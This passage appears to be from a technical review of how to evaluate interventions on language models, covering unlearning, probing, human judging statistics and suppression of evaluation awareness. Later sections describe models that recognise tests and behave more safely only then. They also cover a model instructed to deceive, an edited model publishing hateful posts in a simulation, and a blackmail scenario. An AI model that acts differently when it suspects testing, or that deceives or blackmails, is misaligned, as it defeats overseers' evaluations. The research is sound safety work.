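In another check, they kept the birthdays in the model by freezing the layers that held them and applying unlearning only to the later layers. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test could still fail if a model hid each fact in a different place. It also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others.

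### Has removal improved?

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo even an idealised form of unlearning, in which the model learns to imitate another model that never saw the unwanted data. Training a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the unlearned one worked better, because the new model learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted ability. They also developed a version that starts from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model.

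Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along the few directions where activations vary most, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change along those directions. They compared two ways of avoiding these directions. One removes them from each training update, and the other, which is new, removes them from the training objective. The table shows accuracy on questions about cyber-attacks.

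| Unlearning method | General knowledge | Cyber questions, after unlearning | Cyber questions, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking (makes some layers' outputs unlike the originals) | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, new objective | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking, filtered updates | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking, both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

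Before retraining, all five treated models score similarly on the cyber questions. After retraining, two are almost back to the original score, while the best is only a few points above guessing and has kept nearly all its general knowledge. Most of that gain comes from filtering the updates, since the new objective helped little on its own.

Other results are less encouraging. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that facts can still be recovered after unlearning, often more easily through questions that take several steps of reasoning than through direct ones. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated material can bring back erased knowledge, mostly by reversing the changes the erasure made.

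Recovery is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some of it may be new learning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies networks that store facts as links between entities, therefore applies the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the unwanted facts. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar baseline for language models. Its method changes how training updates the weights, which reduced recovery for every unlearning objective tested. With the best objective, the model stayed close throughout the retraining to one never trained on the data.

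The engineers could fine-tune the changed chatbot on a few rude replies about refunds and see whether it also becomes rude about deliveries. They would need to do the same to a similar chatbot that was never rude, because any chatbot might learn to be rude in general from such examples.

### Readable but unused

The main objection to retrained probes is that a model may carry information it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, but probes on these networks still told past from present in new sentences about 80% of the time, as often as probes on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with, and probe accuracy was close to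 60% when training began from random vectors instead.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. They removed these properties from its last layer by iterative nullspace projection and measured how well it could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Word prediction, unmodified | Property removed | Random directions removed |
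|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt the predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than the control, so that information did matter. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 directions, and removing that many at random also ruined the predictions.

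Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely partly on features that merely correlate with a property, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the features the probe uses can then damage something other than the property, and that damage looks like evidence that the model used the property. The same flaw affects retrained detectors, so a new rudeness probe might succeed by detecting angry customers, even if the chatbot no longer treats them rudely.

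More precise erasure reduces the damage. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment and removed 17 dimensions, where nullspace projection had removed 360. The largest effect moved from layer 6 to layer 11. If *LEACE* is right, the nullspace projection result had placed the largest effect in the wrong layer.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why even a probe that responds to the right property may read a direction that is poor for changing behaviour. Suppose rudeness raises activation A, while the length of a complaint raises A and B equally. The best probe for rudeness reads A − B, because subtracting B cancels the effect of length. But rudeness has no effect on B, so steering along A − B changes B needlessly.

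In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) distinguished the features a truth probe reads from those the model uses, in a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They listed the sparse-autoencoder features that the probe weighted most and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive, and found that only about 12% were on both lists. On statements not used to rank the features, ablating features from both lists changed 12.2% of answers. Ablating the same number of features found only on the probe's list changed 8.5%, and ablating random features changed 1.0%. The paper's headline figures, up to 27% against 6%, are much further apart, partly because the 27% comes from ablating a larger set of features. Ablating the shared features did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 answers changed from true to false and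 only 4 from false to true.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a retrained probe that detected the truth without any sign that the model used the information the probe detected. A conventional truth probe, fitted only to a model's answers to allies, stopped working at some layers when the model answered rivals. A new linear probe fitted to both situations identified the truth perfectly. But steering gently along the new probe's direction had no effect on one model that always misled rivals. That model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at any strength tried, though stronger steering might have worked.

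If a retrained probe finds rudeness in the changed chatbot, the engineers should ablate the directions it reads, ablate an equal number of random directions for comparison, and see whether the replies change. If neither ablation changes the replies, the finding is no reason to reject the intervention, though the rudeness could return with further training. But if the company had promised to delete customers' personal details from the model, being able to recover them would break that promise even if the chatbot never mentioned them.

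## Ask human judges

Customers see the chatbot's replies, not its activations, so the engineers also need people to judge some of those replies by the written definition. With a few hundred human labels, they can work out how much less rude the chatbot became when its flag rate fell from 20% to 5%.

### From flags to rude replies

Let θ be the true share of rude replies, s the share of rude replies that the classifier flags (its sensitivity), and f the share of civil replies that it flags by mistake (its false-positive rate). Both groups contribute flags, so the flag rate p is:

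p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Suppose people labelled replies from the original chatbot and found that the classifier flags 90% of rude replies and 2% of civil ones. The true rate of rudeness was then 0.18/0.88, or 20.5%. If the classifier still flags 90% of rude replies after the ablation, the new rate is 0.03/0.88, or 3.4%, a fall of 83%. But if the ablation removed the swearing and left the sarcasm, the classifier might now flag only 40% of rude replies. The new rate would then be 0.03/0.38, or 7.9%, a fall of 61%. If the classifier flagged only 17%, the chatbot would be about as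 rude as before.

| Per 1,000 replies (rounded) | Original chatbot | Changed chatbot, 90% caught | Changed chatbot, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 205 | 34 | 79 |
| Rude and flagged | 184 | 31 | 32 |
| Civil but flagged | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| Rude but not flagged | 20 | 3 | 47 |

Someone who read only the 50 flagged replies from the changed chatbot would find nearly the same number of rude ones in either case (31 or 32). The two cases differ in the 950 unflagged replies, of which 3 or 47 are rude, so people have to read some of those too.

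### Why old labels won't do

Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays correct when the share of bad replies changes, provided that s and f stay the same. An intervention can easily change s or f, because it may change how the chatbot expresses rudeness as well as how often. Engineers who reused the old 90% would report a share of 3.4% when the true share was 7.9%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of a judge model, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

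The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The difference s − f was only 0.09 for Gemma, against 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any error. Using separate labels for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the formula's interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Two unrelated models probably differ more than a chatbot does before and after one ablation, but the engineers can't know that without labelling replies from the changed chatbot.

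*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the same condition. It uses error rates from a labelled set to correct a judge's estimates of how often two reviewers make similar points. The set contains no pairs of human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the error rates carry over to such pairs.

### Set up the reading

The engineers should send the same new complaints to both the original and the changed chatbot, shuffle the replies, and hide which chatbot wrote each one. Readers may judge a reply more leniently if they know it comes from the improved version, or if they have become used to insults by reading all the old replies first.

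*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) is a good example to follow. Ten annotators rated responses to 50 prompts. The responses came from an unsteered model and two steered versions of it, and were shuffled and unlabeled. The annotators answered one question about whether the response did the task and another about the quality of the text.

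The readers shouldn't see the classifier's score either. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two authors checked a judge model by marking whether they agreed with each of its ratings, which could have biased them towards agreeing. Even so, they disagreed with each other about at least one rating for 47 of 100 texts.

Rude replies are now rare, so the engineers can save effort by reading a larger share of the flagged ones. Suppose the changed chatbot answers 20,000 complaints and the classifier flags 1,000 of the replies. People read 100 flagged replies and find 63 rude ones, then read 400 unflagged replies and find 20. The estimated rate is:

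0.05 × 63% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.9%

The unweighted share of rude replies in the pile, 83 out of 500 or 16.6%, is far too high an estimate because flagged replies are overrepresented in the pile. The weighted figures also give the classifier's new sensitivity. Flagged replies contribute about 3.2 of the 7.9 percentage points, so the classifier catches about 40% of the rude replies.

Human judges need separate questions about whether a reply is rude, whether it is fluent and whether it deals with the complaint, because a reply can do well on one and badly on another. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered a model towards accepting changes to itself, then asked whether it would mind adopting the style of a particular book. Under strong steering, the model replied "what kind of book you want to hear what you're ready to tell me". A judge model gave this reply +3 for willingness, on a scale from −5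 to +5, but 0 out of 2 for fluency. A chatbot that answers every complaint with "I see" would pass on rudeness and fluency, so only the question about the complaint would reveal the problem.

### Agreement beyond chance

At least two people should judge some of the same replies, so that the engineers can see whether the definition is clear enough to use. The percentage of replies on which they agree is misleading when rudeness is rare, because two people who call nearly everything civil will usually agree. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

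κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people read the same 200 replies and each calls 20 of them rude, but only 10 replies are on both lists. They agree on 180 replies, or 90%. If each had picked 10% of the replies at random, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

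In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a judge model and a separate harm classifier agreed on 94.9% of 45,200 responses, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74. The judge counted 10.0% of the responses as harmful and the classifier 11.5%, so they would have agreed on about 81% by chance.

Agreement can also vary by question. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) rated 1,200 outputs themselves, without knowing which method produced each, and compared their ratings with a judge model's. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.78 for whether a wanted concept appeared, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for whether the output followed the instruction.

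Much of the disagreement about instructions came from one kind of answer. For instance, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", the model defined the word "belief". The judge gave such answers full marks, but the human raters did not. A single overall rating would have made this difference much harder to find.

### How many replies to read

If people read n randomly chosen replies, the 95% margin of error on the share of rude ones is about:

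1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

If the true rate is 7.9%, a sample of 500 replies gives a margin of error of 2.4 points, which is enough to rule out 3.4%. A margin of one point would take about 2,800 replies. About 40 of the 500 would be rude, which would put the classifier's sensitivity at 40%, give or take 15 points, and so also rule out the old figure of 90%.

The engineers also have the classifier's verdicts on all 20,000 replies. The table compares three ways of using them with 500 random human labels.

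| Method | Margin if the true rate is 3.4% and 90% are caught | Margin if the true rate is 7.9% and 40% are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Count the rude replies in the human sample | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Correct the flag rate with the formula | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Count, then adjust for chance differences in flags | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |

The formula is barely better than counting when the classifier is good and much worse when the classifier is poor, because the formula then divides errors in the estimates of s and f by a small number. The third method, PPI++, starts from the human count and shifts it a little if the share of flags in the sample differs from the share in the full set. When the classifier is poor, PPI++ gives it little weight. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested, although its intervals for the difference between Gemma and Qwen in biology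 mostly missed the true value.

The weighted sample of 100 flagged and 400 unflagged replies also has a margin of about 2.1 points, so the changed chatbot is rude in 5.8–10.0% of replies. If the original rate was exactly 20.5%, rudeness has fallen by 51–72%.

Often a company wants to know only whether a failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge. If the limit is α, the flag rate at that limit would be:

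α′ = f + (s − f)α

The model passes only if its flag rate is below:

α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′)/N + α²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀)

N is the number of replies that the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good replies that people labelled. With large enough samples, a model that is really at or above the limit passes at most about 5% of the time.

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 10% of replies are rude. With a sensitivity of 40% and 500 labels, α′ is 5.8% and the pass mark is 4.2%, so a flag rate of 5% fails. Someone who treated the flag rate as the true rate of rude replies would have compared 5% with 10% and passed the chatbot.

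Feng and colleagues also prove when a judge is worth using at all. With large samples, their test beats a test on the human labels alone only if:

(s − f)² > [α²s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

For the chatbot, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.65, so the engineers should base their test on the human labels alone. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful replies, the judge helped considerably when it was accurate but often did not help when it was weak. Methods of the PPI++ type usually detected safe models more often than the new test did. Feng and colleagues defend the new test as easier to interpret because it shows the judge's error rates. Its approximations become poor when failures are very rare, and it treats the human labels as correct.

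### Toxicity scores and human ratings in 2021

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), is an early comparison of classifier scores with human ratings after strong interventions. They measured the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. To reduce toxicity, they filtered toxic documents out of the model's training data, discarded outputs that a second classifier scored as toxic, and steered the model's activations with a probe during generation.

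With all three methods together, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs scored as toxic fell from 87% to 8% after toxic prompts, and from 44% to 1% after harmless ones. At least three people rated each of up to 300 outputs per version of the model. These samples included extra high-scoring outputs, and weights corrected for the imbalance. Average human ratings of toxicity also fell, roughly in line with the scores.

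After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the outputs that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. One that scored 0.90 described a beer with a hint of spiciness. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the original model.

When rude replies become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged replies, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. In the chatbot example, this effect alone raises the share of flagged replies that are civil from 8% to 39%. A larger share of false alarms therefore doesn't show that a classifier has become worse, but it does mean that lowering the score further may mostly remove harmless text.

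The training filter had already removed harmless text about minorities. Welbl and colleagues found that the filtered models were worse at predicting text for every group. The decline was larger for sentences about female actors than for sentences about male actors, although the original model had predicted both equally well. It was also larger for text about marginalized ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same difference between dialects.

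Human raters did not notice this loss, because someone who reads one output at a time can't see which subjects a model has become worse at. They rated the filtered model's outputs about as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant as before.

### Swear words removed, insults kept

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared human preferences with automatic scores and judge models. A language model rewrote 60 offensive texts in two ways: guided, where it received the harmful words and had to change only those, and unguided, where it could rewrite the whole sentence. The edits came from prompts rather than changes inside the model, but the evaluation problem is the same.

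All 31 raters compared all 60 pairs without knowing which version was which. They preferred the unguided rewrite for 39 texts and the guided one for 15, with no clear winner for six. For the milder texts, the unguided rewrite won 26 to 1. For the stronger ones, the guided rewrite won 14 to 13. (Park assigned some of the texts to these groups without an independent check, so the contrast may not hold elsewhere.)

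Raters who chose an unguided rewrite mostly said that the other version left in too much harm or that theirs removed more, while those who chose a guided rewrite mostly said that the other version changed too much. In one case, the guided rewrite deleted a swear word but still called someone a waste of space, and raters preferred the unguided one by 25 to 4. Guided rewriting could also reverse the meaning, as when it turned "a dumb comment" into "a thoughtful comment".

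The automatic scores could favor either method, depending on how they were weighted. Park combined measures of toxicity reduction and similarity to the original into one score and applied it to 30 of the pairs. Guided rewriting won 86.7% of comparisons when only similarity counted and 23.3% when only toxicity reduction counted.

Two judge models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferred unguided rewriting overall, as people did, but they missed the contrast between strong and mild texts. GPT-4o matched the human choice on 67% of the texts where both it and people had a clear preference, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 69%. A judge that always chose the unguided version would have matched people on 72% of the texts with a clear human winner. Kappa was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini, so the judges agreed with people on individual texts no better than chance.

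### Safe but meaningless replies

A classifier's labels can match people's almost perfectly and still be misleading about the effect of an intervention. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of six language models to stop them complying with harmful requests. Two annotators labelled the replies of one model, Qwen2-7B, to 100 requests, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The classifier's labels matched theirs on at least 95% of replies in every test, in English and Chinese.

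For the main editing method in English, the classifier counted 84 unsafe replies before the edit and 7 after it. People counted 88 and 3, so the real fall was larger than the classifier measured, the opposite of what happened with the rude chatbot. The classifier and the people agreed on 96% of replies both times, but these counts imply that kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.58, because unsafe replies became so rare. Three unsafe replies are too few to reliably estimate the classifier's sensitivity after the edit.

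Dong and colleagues checked Qwen2-7B because its text degenerated least. In a separate test on 50 requests with strong edits, nearly all the unsafe replies disappeared from the six models, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing but repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." Degenerate text could account for almost the whole drop in unsafe replies from those three models. Only Qwen2-7B avoided noticeable repetition, but it too began to repeat itself under the second editing method. The program that counted repetition caught only extreme cases, so it may have missed other kinds of broken text.

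Human judges who labelled only safety would have missed this, since "Car. Car. Car." is a safe reply. Dong and colleagues therefore began to count a reply as a failure if it was unsafe or repetitive, and used the total number of failures to choose gentler settings for the edits.

### The limits of human readers

Reading replies takes a lot of time. If three people each read 500 replies at a minute apiece, they need 25 hours in total, and they have to start again after every new intervention. The work can also be unpleasant. Welbl and colleagues surveyed their annotators, and 62% said that rating toxic text affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text. Many human checks are therefore small. *MetaSteer* (2026), for example, compared its judge model with one person on 50 outputs.

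People also disagree. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), when five people rated steered text for the AxBench benchmark, their scores had a correlation of only 0.57 with one another. The judge model's correlation with them was 0.58, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. Clearer instructions would help, since Welbl and colleagues' raters could not tell whether sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes or quotations of toxic text should count as toxic. But some disagreement would remain, because people differ in what they find insulting.

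Fluent text can also mislead a reader. Suppose the chatbot politely tells a customer that the company never refunds opened items, when in fact it does. A reader who doesn't know the policy will probably rate the reply as civil and helpful. The engineers should give readers the company's policy and the customer's order, and ask them to check the reply against both before rating it.

Some properties don't appear in a reply. The human grader who checked labels for evaluation awareness could confirm that a model had mentioned a test, but couldn't tell whether a model that didn't mention a test had noticed one. Other properties appear only across many replies. If the chatbot refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names, each refusal may be polite, and a reader who sees them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

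## Measure the behaviour itself, with matched controls

People who read the chatbot's replies can't tell whether it would treat a real customer the same way. If it recognises the engineers' complaints as a test, it may be civil only during the test. Developers have the same worry about safety tests of large models, so some suppress evaluation awareness while the model runs, hoping it will act as it does in ordinary use. They often judge the result by counting how often the model mentions a test. That count is another detector's score, and it can fall while the model still treats tests differently.

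### Fewer mentions, more recognition

Mentions of a test in a model's outputs can make an evaluation useless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

A model that rarely mentions tests may still recognise them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two models from Anthropic. When the Institute asked Claude Opus 4.5 after an interaction whether it had been a test, the model recognised 12.5% of the tests. Its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 had mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%, so a count of mentions would have ranked the two models the wrong way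 round. (The question may itself prompt a model to recognise a test that it had missed, so the first pair of figures isn't a clean measure either.)

Mentions of being tested also track internal signals poorly on individual prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a probe separated test prompts from real users' prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. The correlation between the probe's score and the amount of awareness in the output never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated at least as strongly. Steering towards tests made the models mention them more, but steering the other way didn't reliably reduce mentions, because they were already close to zero.

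### Models with a known sign

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to do something harmless and easy to count whenever it recognises a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python type hints, which are labels for the kind of value a variable holds, such as "age: int". Type hints don't change how the program runs.

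Hua and colleagues first continued the model's pretraining on documents saying that it uses type hints in evaluations but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means it is in an evaluation. They then trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings through expert iteration, in which a model writes many answers and trains on those that show the wanted behaviour. The finished model wrote type hints more often in evaluations than in deployment.

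They built a steering direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". When they steered the model towards deployment, it wrote programs as it would in deployment, even though the evaluation cue was still in the prompt. They had computed the direction from the original model, before the extra training, so the direction could not have encoded the type-hint habit.

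The type hints matter because the researchers know what the right answer is. Suppose such a model uses them in 60% of programs in tests and 10% in ordinary use:

| What the edit did | Type hints in tests | Type hints in use |
|---|---|---|
| Made the model treat tests as ordinary use | 10% | 10% |
| Removed only the mentions of tests | 60% | 10% |
| Suppressed type hints directly | 0% | 0% |

A successful edit should lower the rate in tests to the rate in use, without changing the rate in use. Someone who checked only that the rate in tests had fallen could mistake the last row for success. The researchers should also explicitly ask the edited model for type hints, to confirm that it can still write them.

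Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) produced something like the middle row in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They used models with the same habit and removed mentions of a test by resampling, which replaces the parts of the reasoning that contain them with new text from the same model. By the end, their detector found no mentions. A model based on Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones, and the gap was 65.3 points in a smaller model based on Qwen3.5.

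A count of mentions would have given both models a perfect score. But the remaining gap doesn't prove that either model still recognised the test in any rich sense, because training may have linked the cues directly to type hints. The distinction hardly matters to an evaluator, since either way the test fails to show how the model behaves in use.

### One edit, two effects

Most models have no such sign, and evaluators care about behaviour like refusing harmful requests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, show how hard it is to interpret a change in refusals. They worked at the University of Tokyo with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, and three versions of the open model OLMo 3. For QwQ-32B, they chose and changed the neurons as follows:

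1. They ran the model five times on each of 176 harmful tasks from a test set called AgentHarm. GPT-5-mini quoted every clause in which the model's reasoning suspected a test.
2. For each neuron, they compared its activations on the sentences containing those clauses with its activations on the rest of the same reasoning. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which has the same formula as the d′ for detectors.
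3. They ranked all 1.77 million neurons by the size of d, whether positive or negative, and took the top 1,000, 5,000 or more.
4. They held each chosen neuron at its average on the rest of the reasoning, from the start of the prompt to the end of the answer.
5. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen neurons, taking as many from each layer as in the real edit and none from the top 50,000.

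Between 12.6% and 51.8% of replies mentioned a test, depending on the model and test set. Changing 5,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, cut that share to at most 1.4%, while changing random neurons had little effect. Scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following questions did not clearly change, although each condition had only about 100 questions per subject and two runs.

GPT-5-mini supplied the labels for choosing the neurons and graded the result, but a simple word count supports its grading. With 30,000 neurons changed, the share of QwQ-32B's reasoning traces containing the word "testing" fell from 13.9% to 0.2%, while the share containing "instructions" fell only from 47.5% to 43.6%.

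Feng and colleagues then checked whether the model was still aware of being tested but had stopped saying so. They built a probe from prompts they had not used to choose the neurons. It separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.81, though they chose the probe's layer using the same 120 prompts on which they measured this AUROC. They fed the model recorded sentences that mentioned a test, so that the text was identical with and without the edit. Changing 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's score by 4.09, compared with 0.48 for random neurons.

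The result was less clear when the score was measured after the model had read the prompt but before it began to reason. Editing the chosen neurons lowered the score by 1.98, but editing random ones lowered it by 1.07, so just over half of the drop would have occurred without targeting awareness. The probe also came from the unedited model, so it could miss awareness that had moved to other directions.

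QwQ-32B's refusal rate on SorryBench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, also fell, from 59.7% before the edit to 54.0% with 10,000 neurons changed. This could mean that the model had been refusing because it recognised the test, and would be less safe in use, but the neurons might also influence refusal directly.

One check is to look only at requests where the model didn't mention a test before or after the edit. Changing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these requests from 56.5% to 46.4%, while changing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Removing mentions of a test could not have caused this drop, because these responses never contained any.

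Next, Feng and colleagues repeated the edit without letting it change refusal directly. They computed a refusal direction at each layer by contrasting prompts the model refuses with prompts it accepts. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and Δ is the change the edit makes to a layer's output, they applied this change instead:

Δ − (r·Δ)r

This removes the part of the change that lies along r and keeps the rest. Mentions of tests stayed about as rare, but refusals rose from 54.0% to 57.3%.

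The total fall of 5.7 points therefore has three parts, with 95% intervals for the shares:

| Part of the fall in refusals | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the refusal direction | 3.3 | 57% (35 to 83%) |
| Other changes, in replies that had mentioned a test | 0.2 | 4% (−6 to 12%) |
| Other changes, in replies that had not | 2.2 | 39% (16 to 62%) |

The second row shows the most that removing the mentions could explain. For edits of 5,000 to 20,000 neurons, this maximum ranged from 4% to 10%, while the direct effect ranged from 48% to 57%. The third row may include the effect of unspoken awareness, but it also includes any other side effect.

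Only 108 of about 1,320 unedited replies mentioned a test, so removing the mentions could not have changed the total much. The model also refused more than 90% of those requests, and it still refused most of them after the edit. Mentions could matter more if they appeared in half of a model's replies, or if the model were less likely to refuse the requests.

In one AgentHarm example, a user asked the model to post hateful comments about refugees. The unedited model refused after reasoning that the request might be a test. With 30,000 neurons changed, it published the posts in the simulated environment. With the refusal component kept, it refused and didn't mention a test.

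Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators could suppress awareness in this way as long as they preserve the refusal component. This is sensible if the neurons directly affect refusal only because the model happens to store awareness and refusal together. But the neurons may increase refusal because they detect a test. In that case the increase is part of how awareness makes the model behave better, and it would be absent in ordinary use, so preserving it would make the model look safer than it is. To settle this for QwQ-32B, we would need to know how often it refuses in ordinary use.

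A smaller edit, which changed 1,000 neurons, avoids some of the difficulty. It substantially reduced mentions of being tested, while refusals on AgentHarm stayed near their original level. On another test set, whose prompts contained many cues that they were tests, the same edit reduced the share of replies showing awareness of being tested from 18.7% to 2.7%.

Steering was less selective, with a clearer effect on refusal than on the awareness it was meant to suppress. Feng and colleagues used the 16 pairs of prompts from the type-hint study to steer QwQ-32B away from awareness. On AgentHarm, refusals fell from 31.0% to 23.1%, but mentions fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, which could be chance.

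### What a control must match

A matched control is an edit of the same size and in the same place as the intervention, with no intended connection to the property. For steering, researchers usually take a random direction and scale it to the steering vector's length. For ablation, they ablate random neurons from the same layers. The control shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all.

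Even a random edit can move behaviour in a consistent direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a story-writing model towards and away from social events. At the highest strength, steering towards them raised their share by 26.1 percentage points compared with no steering, and steering away lowered it by 32.7 points. But steering in a random direction at that strength also lowered the share, by 7.8 points. Compared with this random control, the rise was 33.9 points and the fall was 24.9, so about a quarter of the apparent fall had nothing to do with the chosen direction.

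A single random direction may be unusually mild or unusually disruptive, so the control should include several. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the measure of deception by omission was 49.7 without steering and ranged from 40.2 to 63.8 across six random directions at the highest strength. One direction built to suppress deception lowered it to 14.2, well below that range.

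The results for outright fabrication show why matched controls are needed. At full strength, the same type of direction lowered this measure from 6.2 to 3.7, a 40% reduction, but the random directions ranged from 3.1 to 11.8, so at least one of them did better. At a third of that strength, the chosen direction had a larger effect, lowering the measure to 1.0, and no random direction matched it (they ranged from 4.5 to 7.0).

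The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If the real edit is no different from k random ones, each of the k + 1 edits is equally likely to have the largest effect. The chance that the real one comes first is then:

1 / (k + 1)

An edit that works no better than a random one has a 50% chance of beating one random control, a 14% chance of beating all of six, and a 5% chance of beating all of 19. If the researchers chose their edit from hundreds of candidates by its effect on the same test, they also need to choose each random control through the same search, or test the chosen edit on new data.

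### The book on the shelf

Random directions may be too weak a control. In 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiments using GLM-5, a large open-weight model. The team placed the model in a simulated office where it had an opportunity to blackmail someone. As controls, the team built directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or safety, such as one about a book on the bottom shelf and another about a book on the top shelf.

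Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-written news summary, reports that the bookshelf direction changed the blackmail rate about as much as the direction built to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say it was in a test and refrain from blackmail. If the team had named this direction "awareness", the results would have looked like strong support for the name.

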